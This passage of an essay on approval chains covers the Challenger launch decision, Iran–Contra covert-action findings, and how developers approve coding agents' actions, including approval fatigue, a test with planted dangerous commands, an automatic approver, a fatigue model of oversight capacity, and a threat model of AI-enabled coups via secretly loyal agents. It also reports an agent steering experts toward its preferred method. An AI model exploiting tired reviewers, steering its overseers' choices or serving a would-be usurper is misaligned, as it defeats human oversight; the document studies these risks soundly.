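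President Reagan appointed the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, to investigate. It published its report in June 1986.

### Who certified what to whom

NASA approved each flight in stages, beginning with the companies that built the parts.

| Level | Who answered for Challenger's boosters | What they approved |
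|---|---|---|
| IV | Joe Kilminster of Morton Thiokol, the manufacturer | That the boosters were ready to fly, in writing |
| III | Lawrence Mulloy, booster manager at NASA's Marshall center in Alabama, and his superior, Stanley Reinartz | Thiokol's certificate |
| II | Arnold Aldrich, manager of the shuttle programme, in Houston | That every part of the shuttle had been built, tested and checked |
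| I | Jesse Moore, head of space flight at NASA headquarters | That the whole shuttle was ready |

A NASA chart given to the Commission lists four booster reviews at Marshall. Thiokol held one before those, so the boosters had passed five reviews before anyone outside the two organisations had a say.

Level I normally met about two weeks before a launch, and another meeting followed a day before. A Mission Management Team took over for the last 48 hours. For Challenger, Thiokol signed on 9 January and Level I met on the 15th. The Commission found that NASA had followed the procedure. It also found no mention of trouble with the seals in the "several inches of paper" the reviews produced.

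### How the damage became normal

Thiokol built each booster in steel segments that crews joined at the launch site. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup for the first, and putty was supposed to keep burning gas away from both.

Tests in 1977 showed that ignition pressure bent the joint open, although the designers had expected it to close. In December 1982 Marshall officially stopped relying on the backup ring. NASA's rules required a backup, so headquarters signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next flight. Glynn Lunney, who then ran Level II, approved it on the understanding that the backup ring would still work in most cases.

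Gas had already burned an O-ring on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, and nobody raised it in the reviews for the third. After gas damaged rings in two joints on a flight in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that it could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches. A test ring had still sealed with 0.095 inches missing. Level I agreed to keep flying with this margin of about 5 percent.

An appendix to the Commission's report traces what each review heard after that. These are some of the statements that reached Level I:

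| Level I review | What had happened | What Level I heard |
|---|---|---|
| March 1984 | Erosion in two joints | "Acceptable" erosion, with the analysis and tests |
| September 1984 | Erosion in two joints, and the first soot past a ring | "Allowable" erosion |
| February 1985 | The worst leak so far, on the coldest launch so far | An acceptable risk |
| September 1985 | Erosion in two places on one ring | "Within experience base" |
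| December 1985 | Erosion in two joints, with gas past one ring | "No 61-B flight anomalies" (61-B was the flight's number) |

The last statement looks plainly false, but by then Marshall did not class erosion as an anomaly. It continued to track only problems outside its past experience, and each damaged O-ring widened the range of damage that counted as past experience.

The February 1985 review omitted the most information. On the previous launch, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and soot had blackened the grease behind one ring over nearly a third of its circumference. Thiokol's 18-page analysis at a Marshall review included a warning that low temperature had made a leak more likely. Nine days later, Level I saw one or two charts that left out temperature and listed the risk as acceptable, partly because of "redundancy", meaning the backup ring that NASA had officially stopped relying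 on two years earlier.

### Six waivers

In June 1985, Thiokol took apart the joint between a booster and its nozzle after an April flight. The first sealing ring had burned to a depth of 0.171 inches, while Thiokol's latest model had predicted at most 0.070 inches. That ring had probably never sealed. The second had held but was also damaged.

Mulloy responded by imposing a launch constraint, a formal finding that a problem must be fixed or explained before the shuttle flies again. He then waived it for six flights in a row. He told the Commission that a constraint required him to show at each review that the latest damage was still within the range that tests and past flights supported. NASA's rules also required his office to report the constraint to Level II, but it did not.

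Level I did hear about the burned rings at a review on 2 July, but as a closed problem. Marshall's remedy was to test the joints for leaks at a higher pressure. However, the higher pressure could blow holes in the putty, giving the burning gas a path to the rings. Marshall had already tested four nozzle joints this way, and all four had eroded. According to the Commission, nobody told Moore about the holes, and he left the meeting believing the matter was settled.

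Challenger flew without even a recorded waiver of the launch constraint. In December 1985 Thiokol's Brian Russell proposed closing the problem in the tracking system, although the company was still looking for a solution. When the Commission asked why, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." He understood that the request came from Marshall's director of engineering. Mulloy said that he had rejected the proposal but that staff had entered the closure by mistake, so the constraint did not come up in Challenger's review. The dates fit this explanation poorly, because the entry marking the problem closed is dated 23 January, eight days after Level I met, and an earlier entry records only that Thiokol's request had arrived.

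Level II had also made itself easier to bypass in 1983 when, to streamline the system, it stopped requiring reports on most problems at Level III. Marshall's monthly problem lists for the next two years never went to Aldrich's office. IMDA's advice to keep approval requests short carries the same risk, because an approver who asks for shorter requests doesn't control what they leave out.

### The night of 27 January

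The forecast for the launch site was in the low twenties Fahrenheit overnight and 26°F (−3°C) at the planned launch time. Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned of the forecast that afternoon and were alarmed. During the first telephone conference, at 5:45 p.m., Reinartz's deputy, Judson Lovingood, thought the engineers were recommending a delay and suggested warning Aldrich. Reinartz thought they were only raising questions and decided not to warn Aldrich.

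The main conference began at 8:45 p.m. with 34 people from Thiokol and Marshall. Nobody had thought to invite NASA's safety staff. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the rubber seals, explained that they harden and move more slowly in the cold. He later compared this to filling a crack with a brick instead of a sponge. In Thiokol's tests the previous year, a seal at 100°F had stayed in contact with the metal as the gap opened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not recovered after ten minutes. Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, concluded that NASA should not launch below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown.

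Mulloy and George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, disputed this. Hardy said he was appalled but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April. Another participant pointed out that gas had also leaked past a ring at 75°F. Boisjoly couldn't put a number on the danger when they asked him to.

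Some of these objections were reasonable. Nobody had shown that joints failed below 53°F, and a ring had sealed in two tests at 30°F, though not in a real joint. But Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, countered that he believed NASA had required the boosters to work only down to 40°F. He could see why people might dispute the figure of 53°F, but not how NASA could accept a launch below 40°F. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel. McDonald thought this was absurd, because so much fuel would barely cool in several hours of extreme cold.

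Kilminster had at first declined to recommend a launch. He asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues in Utah, but they took thirty. Jerald Mason, the senior manager there, said they needed to make a management decision. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued again with a sketch and photographs, but stopped when they saw they were not persuading anyone. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision, and at about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed. Nobody spoke, which is unsurprising given that the engineers' own bosses had just overruled them.

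About half an hour later, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich. They told him that bad weather might delay the ships that recovered the boosters from the sea but did not mention the seals.

At 5 a.m. William Lucas, Marshall's director, was told that Thiokol had raised a concern and resolved it, and he saw Kilminster's signed fax. He was outside the chain of approval and told nobody in it. Moore, Aldrich and the launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Challenger took off at 11:38 a.m. with the joint at an estimated 31°F.

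### How an honest summary drops a doubt

Mulloy explained his silence by saying that the seals were "clearly a Level III issue that had been resolved". He may well have believed this. A manager who thinks a question is settled will naturally report the answer and leave out the argument. The next approver then cannot tell a recommendation that everyone supported from one that several engineers had opposed until they gave up.

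Thiokol's fax gave the company's position and was signed by the person who always signed such documents. If NASA had required the fax to list who disagreed and why, Lucas would have read Boisjoly's and Thompson's names at 5 a.m. He testified that he would have objected if he had known how many of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch.

The timing of the gates made things worse, because Level I had approved the flight twelve days before anyone at Thiokol worried about this forecast. After that, Level I would hear of a new problem only if someone chose to report it. At 2 p.m. on the 27th, NASA asked members of the management team, including Mulloy, to call if a problem came up. Mulloy learned of one, but by the time he called Aldrich he no longer regarded it as a problem.

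### Having to prove it was unsafe

Lund told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that its boosters were ready, but that evening it was trying to prove that they were not. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. He did not realise until days later that the roles had switched.

This mattered because the evidence was inconclusive. With inconclusive evidence, a launch goes ahead if the contractor has to show that it is unsafe, but not if the contractor has to show that it is safe. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that Thiokol could never have proved that the joints would fail, since five of them held even on Challenger.

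Something similar happened the next morning with different people. Ice covered much of the launch tower, and Robert Glaysher of Rockwell, which built the orbiter, said the company could not assure NASA that it was safe to fly. Aldrich took this as a reservation rather than a refusal, and NASA's own engineers told him that the ice would not hit the shuttle. The ice did not cause the accident, and the Commission thought Rockwell had been ambiguous. But it criticised NASA for again seeming to want proof that launching was unsafe, so a quarrel between Mulloy and Thiokol can't explain both episodes.

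Thiokol could have made a stronger case with the records it had. The managers looked only at flights with damaged rings, which had happened in both warm and cool weather. The Commission added the undamaged flights. All four flights with joints at 63°F or below had damage in the joints between segments, compared with three of the twenty warmer ones. (One of the twenty lost its boosters at sea, so nobody could inspect them.)

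The higher-pressure leak test might account for part of this, because all four cold flights came after it was introduced on those joints. But six of the fifteen flights after that change had damage, and if temperature had made no difference, the chance that those six would include all four cold flights is about 1 in 90. The true odds were less impressive because the cut-off for a cold flight was chosen afterwards, but they would still have been a good reason to wait for a warmer day.

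### Two explanations

The Commission blamed a flawed decision process. It thought Moore and Aldrich would very probably have postponed the launch if they had known all the facts. They didn't know, it found, because Marshall's managers preferred to solve problems internally. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves to accommodate a major customer. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, summarises the verdict as a failure by managers who knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.

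The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015, first published in 1996), gives more weight to the years before that night. Each time the shuttle flew with damage that the design did not allow and returned safely, the damage looked more normal and the next waiver was easier to grant. Vaughan calls this process the "normalization of deviance". PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary for people who work on patient safety, adds a second cause from the book: NASA's knowledge was scattered among groups that tended towards secrecy.

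The Commission has good evidence for its account of the night before the launch. Lovingood suggested telling Aldrich about Thiokol's concerns, and Reinartz decided against it. Mulloy spoke to Aldrich by telephone about the recovery ships but did not mention the concerns. Failing to report the earlier launch constraint to Level II broke a written rule. The officials' claims that they would have stopped the launch are weaker evidence, because such claims are easy to make after a disaster.

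Headquarters' response to a briefing in August 1985 also makes their claim harder to accept. Thiokol and Marshall presented a detailed history of the damage, called the lack of a good backup seal "most critical", and said it was safe to keep flying. NASA flew the next mission eight days later. The Commission thought the briefing should have led to corrective action before that flight. Headquarters officials said they had never heard about the effect of cold, so their information was incomplete, but they knew enough to ask harder questions.

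That briefing and the changing language of the reviews fit Vaughan's account better. Even Boisjoly had what he called a "comfort basis" for flying in normal conditions. The Commission had partly agreed with this view before Vaughan wrote her book, quoting Feynman's comparison of the flights to Russian roulette, in which each safe return became a reason to lower the standard a little.

But normalisation doesn't fully explain the night of the 27th, because the engineers who objected had lived through the same history. They argued that NASA had no experience of launching at such low temperatures. NASA had for months used experience as its standard to excuse the damage, and if its managers had applied that standard consistently, they would have waited for the temperature to reach 53°F. Vaughan's account is better for the years up to 1985, but the Commission's is better for that night.

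### What NASA changed, and what came back

NASA took 32 months to redesign the boosters and fly again. It moved control of the shuttle programme from Houston to headquarters to improve communication, and set up a safety office there. The Commission had found that the chief engineer's staff of twenty included one person who spent a quarter of their time on shuttle reliability and quality, and another who spent a tenth.

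The new office was weaker than the Commission had wanted. It was supposed to have direct authority over safety throughout NASA, but each space flight center kept its own safety organisation, which still reported to the center's director, who was also in charge of the work being checked.

The shuttle flew 87 missions between its return to flight and the loss of Columbia in 2003, which killed another seven astronauts. The cause was a piece of insulating foam that had struck the wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, in *Report Volume I* (2003), found that schedule pressure, a silent safety programme and too little concern about unexpected results had all returned, though it said NASA was not running the shuttle exactly as it had before Challenger. The shuttle programme had also lost 40 percent of its purchasing power over a decade, and NASA had handed some of its safety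 oversight to contractors.

NASA's design rules did not allow foam to break off and hit the shuttle, but this kept happening on flights that returned safely. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers had come to treat the foam strikes as damage to repair between flights.

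## The Iran–Contra affair and the signing of presidential findings, 1985–1986

In 1985 and 1986, members of President Reagan's National Security Council staff secretly arranged missile sales to Iran and spent some of the profit on the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. US law required the president to approve covert actions and tell Congress about them. Reagan approved the missile sales, in one case after the missiles had arrived, and decided not to tell Congress. His national security adviser, John Poindexter, testified that he had deliberately not asked Reagan about the money for the Contras. Poindexter withheld something he knew was important, whereas the officials who approved Challenger's launch missed a warning because others thought the matter was settled.

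The Tower Commission (1987), which Reagan appointed, had three months to investigate and could not get Poindexter or his aide, Lieutenant Colonel Oliver North, to appear. The Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair (1987) heard both men after granting them immunity, so prosecutors could not use their testimony against them. Lawrence Walsh, an independent counsel, prosecuted several officials and delivered his final report in 1993.

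### Whom a finding protects

In the 1950s, presidents could let others approve covert actions. The State Department's *Note on U.S. Covert Actions* describes a group of officials who approved major programmes on behalf of the president and the secretaries of State and Defense. The Hughes-Ryan Amendment of 1974 required the president to "find" that a CIA operation abroad was important to national security before it began. Officials call this decision a finding. Reagan's own orders required him to approve every covert operation personally and in writing.

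A finding makes one elected person answerable for the decision. It also protects the people who carry it out, because they can prove they had permission, which General Lavelle could not do.

Telling Congress serves a different purpose, because the mistake may be the president's own. The intelligence committees had no veto, but they could object in private, and Congress controlled the money. In extraordinary circumstances, the president could limit advance notice to eight congressional leaders. If he gave no advance notice, he had to inform the committees "in a timely fashion", which the law did not define.

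Attorney General Edwin Meese took this to mean that Reagan could withhold advance notice from everyone. According to *President Reagan*, a chapter of Independent Counsel Walsh's report, the main purpose of the missile sales was to free American hostages in Lebanon, and the administration argued that notice would not be "timely" until they were safe. Under that argument, any delay in freeing the hostages would also delay notice to Congress.

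The Congressional Research Service (2006) describes a 1986 agreement in which the CIA's director, William Casey, promised to notify the Senate intelligence committee before an existing operation first supplied significant military equipment. He reportedly did so several months after Reagan authorised the secret sales to Iran.

Neither requirement gave a say to Nicaraguans living through the Contras' war, or to the Iraqi soldiers who would face Iran's new missiles.

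### Approval after delivery

The staff's main actions had very different kinds of approval, and Congress heard about none of them beforehand.

| Action | Reagan's approval |
|---|---|
| Missiles sent by Israel, August–September 1985 | Probably spoken and in advance, but no finding |
| Missiles sent by Israel with CIA help, November 1985 | A finding signed ten days after delivery |
| Direct American sales, from February 1986 | A finding signed in advance |
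| The Contras' secret supply operation, 1985–1986 | No finding |
| Missile profits spent on the Contras | None, according to Poindexter |

Hezbollah, a militant group with links to Iran, apparently held most or all of the seven American hostages. Israel offered to sell Iran American-made missiles in return for the hostages' release, if the United States would replace them. Secretary of State George Shultz and Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger objected, but the first sales went ahead. Israel sent about 500 anti-tank missiles, and the captors freed one hostage.

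In November, Israel prepared to send 80 anti-aircraft missiles. When a foreign government refused to let the aircraft land, North asked the CIA for help, and an airline the agency secretly owned made the delivery. Only 18 missiles reached Iran, and the captors released nobody.

The CIA's involvement legally required a presidential finding, and none existed. Poindexter recalled in testimony published by Brown University that John McMahon, the agency's deputy director, was very anxious to get one signed. Reagan signed the finding on 5 December, which gave the CIA some legal cover, but by then he could no longer stop the shipment.

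The finding described a simple exchange of arms for hostages and did not mention better relations with Iran, which the administration later presented as a major aim. The CIA had wanted the finding for its own protection but had left the only signed copy with Poindexter. When Meese began an inquiry in November 1986, Poindexter tore it up because he thought it would embarrass the president.

### A finding and its conditions

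Reagan signed a draft of a second finding on 6 January 1986. His chief of staff, Donald Regan, thought the president might have signed it by mistake, and Reagan did not remember signing it. On 17 January he signed a version that differed only by the words "and third parties", but the covering memo had changed much more. Under the new plan, the CIA would buy 4,000 missiles from the Defense Department and sell them to Iran, instead of letting Israel sell them.

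Reagan did not read the memo, but Poindexter briefed him on it. Reagan wrote in his diary that day that he had agreed to sell the missiles, so he understood the most important change.

The memo also provided that the sales would stop if Iran had not secured the release of all the hostages after the first 1,000 missiles. Iran received 1,000 missiles in February and the captors freed nobody, but the staff planned another delivery.

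In May, Reagan agreed to send missile parts on condition that the captors first released all the hostages. Robert McFarlane, Poindexter's predecessor, flew to Tehran to complete the exchange. His plane was carrying some of the parts without his knowledge, and the Iranians kept them. The administration sent the rest in August, although the captors had released only one more hostage, in late July.

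A president can change his mind about a condition, but the Tower Commission found that nobody had periodically reviewed the operation. Reagan therefore kept hearing about the next exchange and had no occasion to ask whether the failure of the last one should have ended the sales.

### Money that passed no gate

North used a private network called the Enterprise, which the retired general Richard Secord ran with a business partner. The Enterprise charged Iran far more for the missiles than it paid the US government. The Los Angeles Times' *Report Puts Ultimate Iran Blame on Reagan* says the congressional committees found a profit of $16.1 million, of which at least $3.8 million went to the Contras. The January finding listed three purposes, all concerning Iran or the hostages.

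The diversion began with money left over from a missile shipment. Israel had advanced $1 million to transport 120 anti-aircraft missiles, but only 18 were sent, so the Enterprise had more than $800,000 left. North told the Enterprise to spend it on the Contras. On 6 December 1985 he told Israeli defence officials that he planned to raise more in the same way, so they knew of the plan nearly a year before Reagan, by his own account, did.

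The diversion supplied only about a tenth of the money for the Contra operation. After Congress cut off military funding for the rebels in October 1984 through the Boland Amendment, Reagan and his staff raised $34 million from foreign governments, and private donors gave another $2.7 million. North used much of the money to run aircraft, a ship and a secret airfield. Reagan had not signed a finding for the diversion or for this much larger operation, but people mostly asked whether he knew about the diversion.

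### "Body and soul"

Reagan had told his advisers to keep the Contras together "body and soul". Like a commander's intent, this instruction gave a purpose and left the method open. He said he also told them to obey the law. The Office of the Independent Counsel called these "two virtually incompatible objectives".

North seems to have wanted a more specific approval. He testified that he sent Poindexter five or six memos about the diversion because he thought the projects "ought to have the authority of the President behind them", according to the Office of the Independent Counsel's *United States v. John M. Poindexter*. Poindexter approved the plan himself. North said he assumed that Reagan had approved it too, until Poindexter told him otherwise in November 1986. If so, North believed for most of a year that he had Reagan's approval, although nobody had asked Reagan for it.

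Poindexter told Congress that he made "a very deliberate decision not to ask the President" about the diversion, according to a transcript from Brown University. He wanted Reagan to be able to deny knowing about it if it leaked. He was certain Reagan would have approved, because the two had discussed the Contras at length. According to Time's *The Admiral Takes the Hit*, he argued that he was only carrying out the president's established policy.

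The White House replied that Reagan would have stopped the diversion if he had known. Both men had reasons to say what they did, so it is hard to know who was right. But Poindexter could easily have found out by asking. Subordinates often misjudge what their commander wants, as Shattuck's officers did, and Poindexter relied on a guess for a decision he knew could damage the president.

### What Reagan knew

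No inquiry found direct evidence that Reagan knew about the diversion. The Office of the Independent Counsel doubted that he would have tolerated Iran's broken promises throughout 1986 unless he knew the sales were helping the Contras. This argument is weak because Reagan asked about the hostages almost every day, and his concern for them explains his persistence just as well.

Reagan certainly knew about other parts of the operation. He welcomed Saudi money for the Contras and received regular briefings on their progress. In April 1985 he called the president of Honduras to ask for help releasing a shipment of Contra weapons that the Honduran army had seized. He denied having "any inkling" that the NSC staff were guiding the rebels' military strategy, and Walsh's office could not prove otherwise.

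Reagan also gave the Tower Commission three different answers about whether he had approved the first Israeli shipments in advance. He said first that he had, then that he had not, and finally that he could not remember (Los Angeles Times, 1987). The commission thought he probably had approved them, and Walsh's office later stated that he had.

Poindexter's testimony is the main evidence that Reagan did not know about the diversion, but there is reason to be cautious about it. North said Casey had proposed a "fall guy" plan, in which North and, if necessary, Poindexter would take the blame. The congressional committees could not rule out that the two men were following this plan when they testified. If Reagan was telling the truth, Poindexter's attempt to protect him made his innocence impossible to prove.

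The committees' majority concluded that if Reagan did not know what his advisers were doing, he should have. The minority report (National Security Archive) called the affair "mistakes in judgment and nothing more". The minority was right that nobody had proved a conspiracy directed by the president, but destroying records and lying to a House committee were worse than mistakes in judgment. In a televised address (American Rhetoric), Reagan denied knowing about the diversion but said that as president he could not escape responsibility.

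### Why a principal may want few gates

Approving an action makes the principal answerable for it, usually creates a record, and lets more people know what is happening. A principal who wants to hide something therefore has good reasons to approve as little as possible.

Reagan and his advisers knew the danger of exposure. At a meeting in June 1984 about foreign money for the Contras, Reagan warned that if the story got out, "we'll all be hanging by our thumbs in front of the White House". In May 1986 Poindexter told North not to discuss his operational work with anyone else, not even Casey. Two days later, North urged him to meet quietly with Reagan, Shultz and Weinberger about the Tehran trip, but Poindexter refused.

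Other officials chose to limit what they learned. Elliott Abrams, the State Department official responsible for Central America, said he had been "careful not to ask North lots of questions". Shultz asked to be told only as much about the Iran operation as he needed to do his job.

Protecting the hostages is a fairly good innocent explanation for keeping the missile sales secret, and Walsh's office accepted that the concern was serious. It is a poor explanation for hiding the Contra operation, which North said was well known to the press in the Soviet Union, Cuba and Nicaragua. It also cannot explain why Poindexter hid the diversion from Reagan, who already knew about the missile sales.

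There is no proof that Reagan asked his staff to keep him ignorant. He habitually left details to his advisers, and a busy principal who just wants fewer interruptions can end up with the same deniability as one who asked not to be told.

### How the operations came out

In August 1986 the House intelligence committee questioned North about press reports that he was helping the Contras, and he lied. Poindexter sent him a message that read, "Well done." The committee's chairman then told other members that the allegations could not be proven.

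On 5 October, Nicaraguan soldiers shot down one of the Enterprise's supply planes and captured an American crew member, Eugene Hasenfus. Poindexter assured Reagan that the government had no connection to the flight, and deniability led Reagan to repeat this false claim to reporters.

The Iran operation became public separately. Leaflets about McFarlane's visit appeared in Tehran in mid-October, and a small Hezbollah newspaper in Lebanon printed the story. A Beirut magazine published it on 3 November, and this time it spread around the world.

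Government investigators discovered the diversion only after these reports had led Meese to start his inquiry. On 22 November a Justice Department official found a memo about the diversion that North had not shredded. Over the following week, North deleted 736 computer messages and Poindexter deleted 5,012. Investigators recovered the messages from the White House Communications Agency's backup tapes, which neither man could erase.

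### A stricter gate

Congress rewrote the rules in 1991, in what Conner's *Intelligence Oversight* calls the first significant reform of intelligence oversight in more than a decade. Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, the president must put a finding in writing within 48 hours of the decision and cannot use it to approve past actions. The finding must name the agencies involved and state whether outsiders will provide money or take part. The president must also tell Congress about significant changes to an approved operation.

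These rules would have invalidated the December 1985 finding. They would also have required a finding for the Contra operation, because agencies may not spend any money available to them on a covert action without one. But they could not have forced Poindexter to tell Reagan about the diversion. The congressional committees had recommended that Congress be told of every finding within 48 hours, but the law still requires only notice "in a timely fashion" when a president gives no advance notice.

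### Agents in place of staff

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that leaders with sufficiently advanced AI could replace human personnel with systems loyal only to them. A very small group, or even one person, could then seize power without winning human supporters. The Iran–Contra affair gives some idea of how much protection human subordinates provide, though it was not a coup.

Officials inside the government did little to check the operations before they became public. Shultz and Weinberger argued against the missile sales, then "distanced themselves", as the Tower Commission put it, while Weinberger's department supplied the missiles. McMahon insisted on a finding but got one only after the delivery. As far as Walsh's office knew, no insider warned Reagan that his denial about Hasenfus's plane was false.

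The human participants were more useful as witnesses than autonomous agents would be. According to the National Archives, North's testimony helped convict Poindexter, though an appeals panel later threw out both men's convictions because their testimony to Congress had tainted the trials. Prosecutors could not use the threat of prison to make an agent testify against its principal. If an uncrewed aircraft had carried the Contras' supplies, the Nicaraguans would have found wreckage but no survivor to question.

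Agents could also make deniability easier to arrange. Poindexter lost his job and faced prison after protecting Reagan, and few people would volunteer for that. A principal could instead give an agent a broad goal, avoid reading its reports, and later blame the software.

On the other hand, agents can leave much better records than people do. Reagan and his staff repeatedly said they could not remember important conversations, but a complete log would record what an agent reported and what its principal answered. Someone else has to keep the log, though. Investigators recovered Poindexter's messages because another office controlled the backup tapes, which went back only to 15 November. If he and North had deleted their files before then, the tapes would not have contained them.

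Developers can also train agents to refuse illegal orders. This could be a stronger check than human conscience, because every copy of a model would have the same training, while a president who wants something illegal done needs only one willing officer. However, Forethought warns that the leaders of AI projects could secretly train systems to be loyal to them. Training can also fail when a principal lies about a task's purpose, as the GTG-1002 hackers did. Reagan's staff might not have needed to lie to an agent about the 1986 missile sales, because they could have shown it the attorney general's advice that the sales were legal.

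## How developers approve the work of coding agents, 2025–2026

Software developers were among the first people to supervise AI agents every day, and their tools record what they approve. These records show that developers accept almost every action an agent asks to take, reject plans far more often, and turn off approval requests as they gain experience. A coding agent can ask its user hundreds of questions in a day, unlike Poindexter, who kept one important question from Reagan.

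### What experienced users do differently

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's agents. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. New users let it approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of their sessions, and the most experienced users did so in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (the work an agent does after one message from the user), compared with 5 percent for new users.

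A user who approves each action can correct the agent by rejecting a request. Once the user turns the requests off, interrupting is the only way to correct the agent before it finishes. Some of the extra interruptions may therefore replace rejections that users can no longer make, which might explain why the two seemingly contradictory trends occur together.

The study has other limits. It covers one company's products, and people who dislike a product stop using it, so the most experienced users are the ones it suited. The figures are averages, so the users who turned off requests may not be the ones who interrupt. The records show only clicks, so they can't establish whether a user who let a turn run to the end read every line or was away from the computer.

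The agent also stops on its own, without being interrupted. In 35 percent of these stops it offered the user a choice of approaches, and in only 11 percent it sought approval for an action. The agent can influence which approach the user picks, although a choice seems to give the user more control than a request for approval, which can be granted out of habit. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 experts analyse data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. At four points there were two defensible methods, and a coin flip decided which one the agent would favour. The experts chose the agent's method 86 percent of the time. When asked later to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent. The agent in this trial argued for its preferred method as well as it honestly could, so a more neutral list of options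 might have had less influence.

The February study also estimates that 0.8 percent of agents' actions are irreversible. If the retailer's database move matched this average, about 32 of its 4,000 actions would be impossible to undo. At thirty seconds each, the head of operations could check them all in sixteen minutes. This is a good argument for adding per-action approval of those actions, provided the software can recognise them in advance. Even people who write guidance on agents disagree about which actions are irreversible, as the example of sent emails showed.

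### Newer figures and a new default

By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission requests switched off, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Sixty-two percent of users had at some point used that setting or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. Nearly half of command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any code in a programming language such as Python, which amounts to allowing almost anything.

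In August, Anthropic made "auto mode", in which software decides whether each action may go ahead, the default for new sessions on most plans. The company said in October that it would do the same in most of its other Claude apps. The February comparison is therefore dated, because users then had to change a setting to get fewer approval requests, which is now the default. Most of Anthropic's staff had switched before the public did. Two of them told the programmer Simon Willison that almost everyone at the company used auto mode.

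One reason for the change is that gates take time even when people answer them well. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) summarises a study that Anthropic published in October about its own workforce. By August, the agents that employees started and steered were working six hours for every hour their users worked. Interactive sessions still sat idle about 80 percent of the time, waiting for a person to reply. Reading everything the agents wrote would have taken even non-technical staff more than half of their working week. One engineer compared the job to babysitting a child who sounds equally alarmed about trivial and serious problems.

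### What a 93 percent approval rate can show

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93 percent of permission requests, and the August figure was 97 percent. Most requests probably deserve approval, so such rates alone are poor evidence of approval fatigue, although the company treats them as a sign of it.

If five requests in a thousand are dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5 percent of requests, more than real users do, and someone who never read anything would approve 100 percent. The approval rate therefore hardly distinguishes the best possible reviewer from the worst. It also combines rejections made because the user spotted a danger with those made because the user had a better idea. The rise from 93 to 97 percent could mean that users had become less careful or that the agents had improved.

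Testing whether people pay attention to permission requests requires planting a dangerous request among the ordinary ones. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers working on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Anthropic's automatic approver blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

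Testers refused the command about 17 percent of the time when they saw it early in a session, but only about 5 percent of the time after 50 or more requests. This looks like approval fatigue, although Anthropic does not say whether it chose at random when to show the command. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been people who clicked quickly from the start.

The 17 percent figure is more worrying, because about five in six testers approved a dangerous command before they had much chance to get tired. They may have approved it out of habit from their normal work, not understood it, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could matter. If the last explanation is right, people are more careful on their own projects than this result suggests. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

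Adding a human check to the automatic one would have helped very little. The software missed 116 of the commands, and the testers caught six of those, so the two checks together would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the software alone.

Some evidence suggests that scrutiny declines gradually over months of use. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) cites a study of more than 11,000 reviews of agents' code, in which the approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and comments on individual lines fell by 22 percent as people used the agents for longer. Fatigue would explain both changes, but so would users learning which jobs an agent does well and giving it more of those.

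### When more requests make an agent less safe

If each request uses up some attention, asking about more actions could let more danger through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, builds a simple model of this. Software gives each action a risk score, lets the low-scoring ones run, and sends the rest to a human reviewer. The reviewer's reliability *r*, meaning the chance of catching a dangerous action, depends on the number of requests *ℓ* that the reviewer has already handled:

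*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

*C* is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests up to which the reviewer catches everything. Each further request lowers reliability by two percentage points, down to a floor of 20 percent. With a capacity of 25, reliability is 60 percent after 45 requests and reaches the floor after 65.

Turan ran the model on 125 actions that a coding agent might take. With a capacity of 25, the safest setting sent 64 percent of the actions to the reviewer, and 42 percent of the dangerous ones still got through. When every action went to the reviewer, 57 percent of the dangerous ones got through. Fewer dangerous actions ran without review, but the tired reviewer approved enough additional ones to raise the total.

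Turan states that the model assumes fatigue and does not measure it. If a reviewer's reliability falls fast enough as requests increase, the best number of requests will always be below the maximum. Nobody has fitted the curve to real people, so the 64 percent figure is no guide to how many requests a company should send. Turan also deliberately chose hard cases, and 83 of the 125 actions needed a human decision or a block. In ordinary work, nearly all of the reviewer's attention would go to harmless requests.

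Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands than a completely exhausted reviewer does in Turan's model. If most reviewers perform this poorly, changing the number of approval requests won't help much. But the testers were glancing at single commands, and someone who reads three reports a day might do better.

Turan also raises the problem that people may disagree about what counts as dangerous. When three AI reviewers with different instructions labelled the same actions, the cautious one labelled 45 safe and the pragmatic one 87. Because the reviewers were AI models playing roles, this shows only that reasonable-sounding standards can lead to very different answers.

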